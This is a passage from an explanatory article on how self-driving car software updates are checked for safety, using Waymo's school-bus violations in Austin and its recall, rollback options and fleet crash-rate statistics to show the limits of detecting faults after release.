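A mileage limit reduces the possible harm even if the prediction is wrong. If a release causes one serious crash per 10 million miles and the limit is 1 million, the expected number of serious crashes before the next review is 0.1. A staged release also keeps the old and new versions on the road at the same time, so the developer can compare them in the same cities and weeks. This removes some of the differences that would distort a before-and-after comparison.

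Tesla's fault was common enough for drivers to notice it overnight, but rarer faults can go unnoticed in the early stages of deployment. Waymo deployed its August release broadly when it was almost a month old, and the first known school-bus case came after that, on 22 September. Waymo then took eight weeks to find the cause, prepare a correction and install it on every affected car.

Citations during the rollout could not have shown quickly that the correction worked. Austin was recording about 1.5 violations a week. If a tenth of the cars had received an update that did nothing, Austin would expect to record only 0.3 violations from them in two weeks, with a 74% chance of none. Waymo's own monitoring also finds cases that lead to no citation, so it may reveal a fault sooner. The chance of detecting one still depends on how many stopped buses the updated cars meet and whether the monitoring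 recognises an illegal pass.

Restoring the old version can be faster than writing a fix. Waymo's earlier software had not shown the school-bus fault, so going back to it might have removed the problem in October, though it would also have undone any improvements in the August release. The recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered this. A company can also restrict when or where its cars drive. Waymo did this after the freeway incidents but refused to do it during school-bus hours in Austin.

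### What fleet crash rates add

Fleet-wide crash rates are more direct evidence of safety than test scores because they measure actual harm. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Axios quotes the company's claim of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures are Waymo's own, and the comparisons are fair only if the human crash rates come from similar roads and conditions.

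A low crash rate is compatible with the school-bus and freeway failures, because Waymo reported no collisions from either. The school-bus violations are still serious, because a child might step out in front of a car that passes a bus. But two dozen violations in one city don't refute a fleet-wide comparison of crashes.

Another weakness of using a fleet average for a release decision is that it usually combines many software versions. If one version drives two million miles a week for 12 weeks, the total of 24 million miles is far too few to measure its death rate, but human drivers would have about 18 reported injuries over that distance at the rates Kalra and Paddock used.

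Even a count of injuries might not show that an already safe fleet had become worse. If the previous version caused 90% fewer injuries than human drivers, the expected number in 24 million miles would be about 1.8. An update that doubled the injury rate would raise the expected number to 3.7. But four or more injuries would occur about 11% of the time without any change in the rate.
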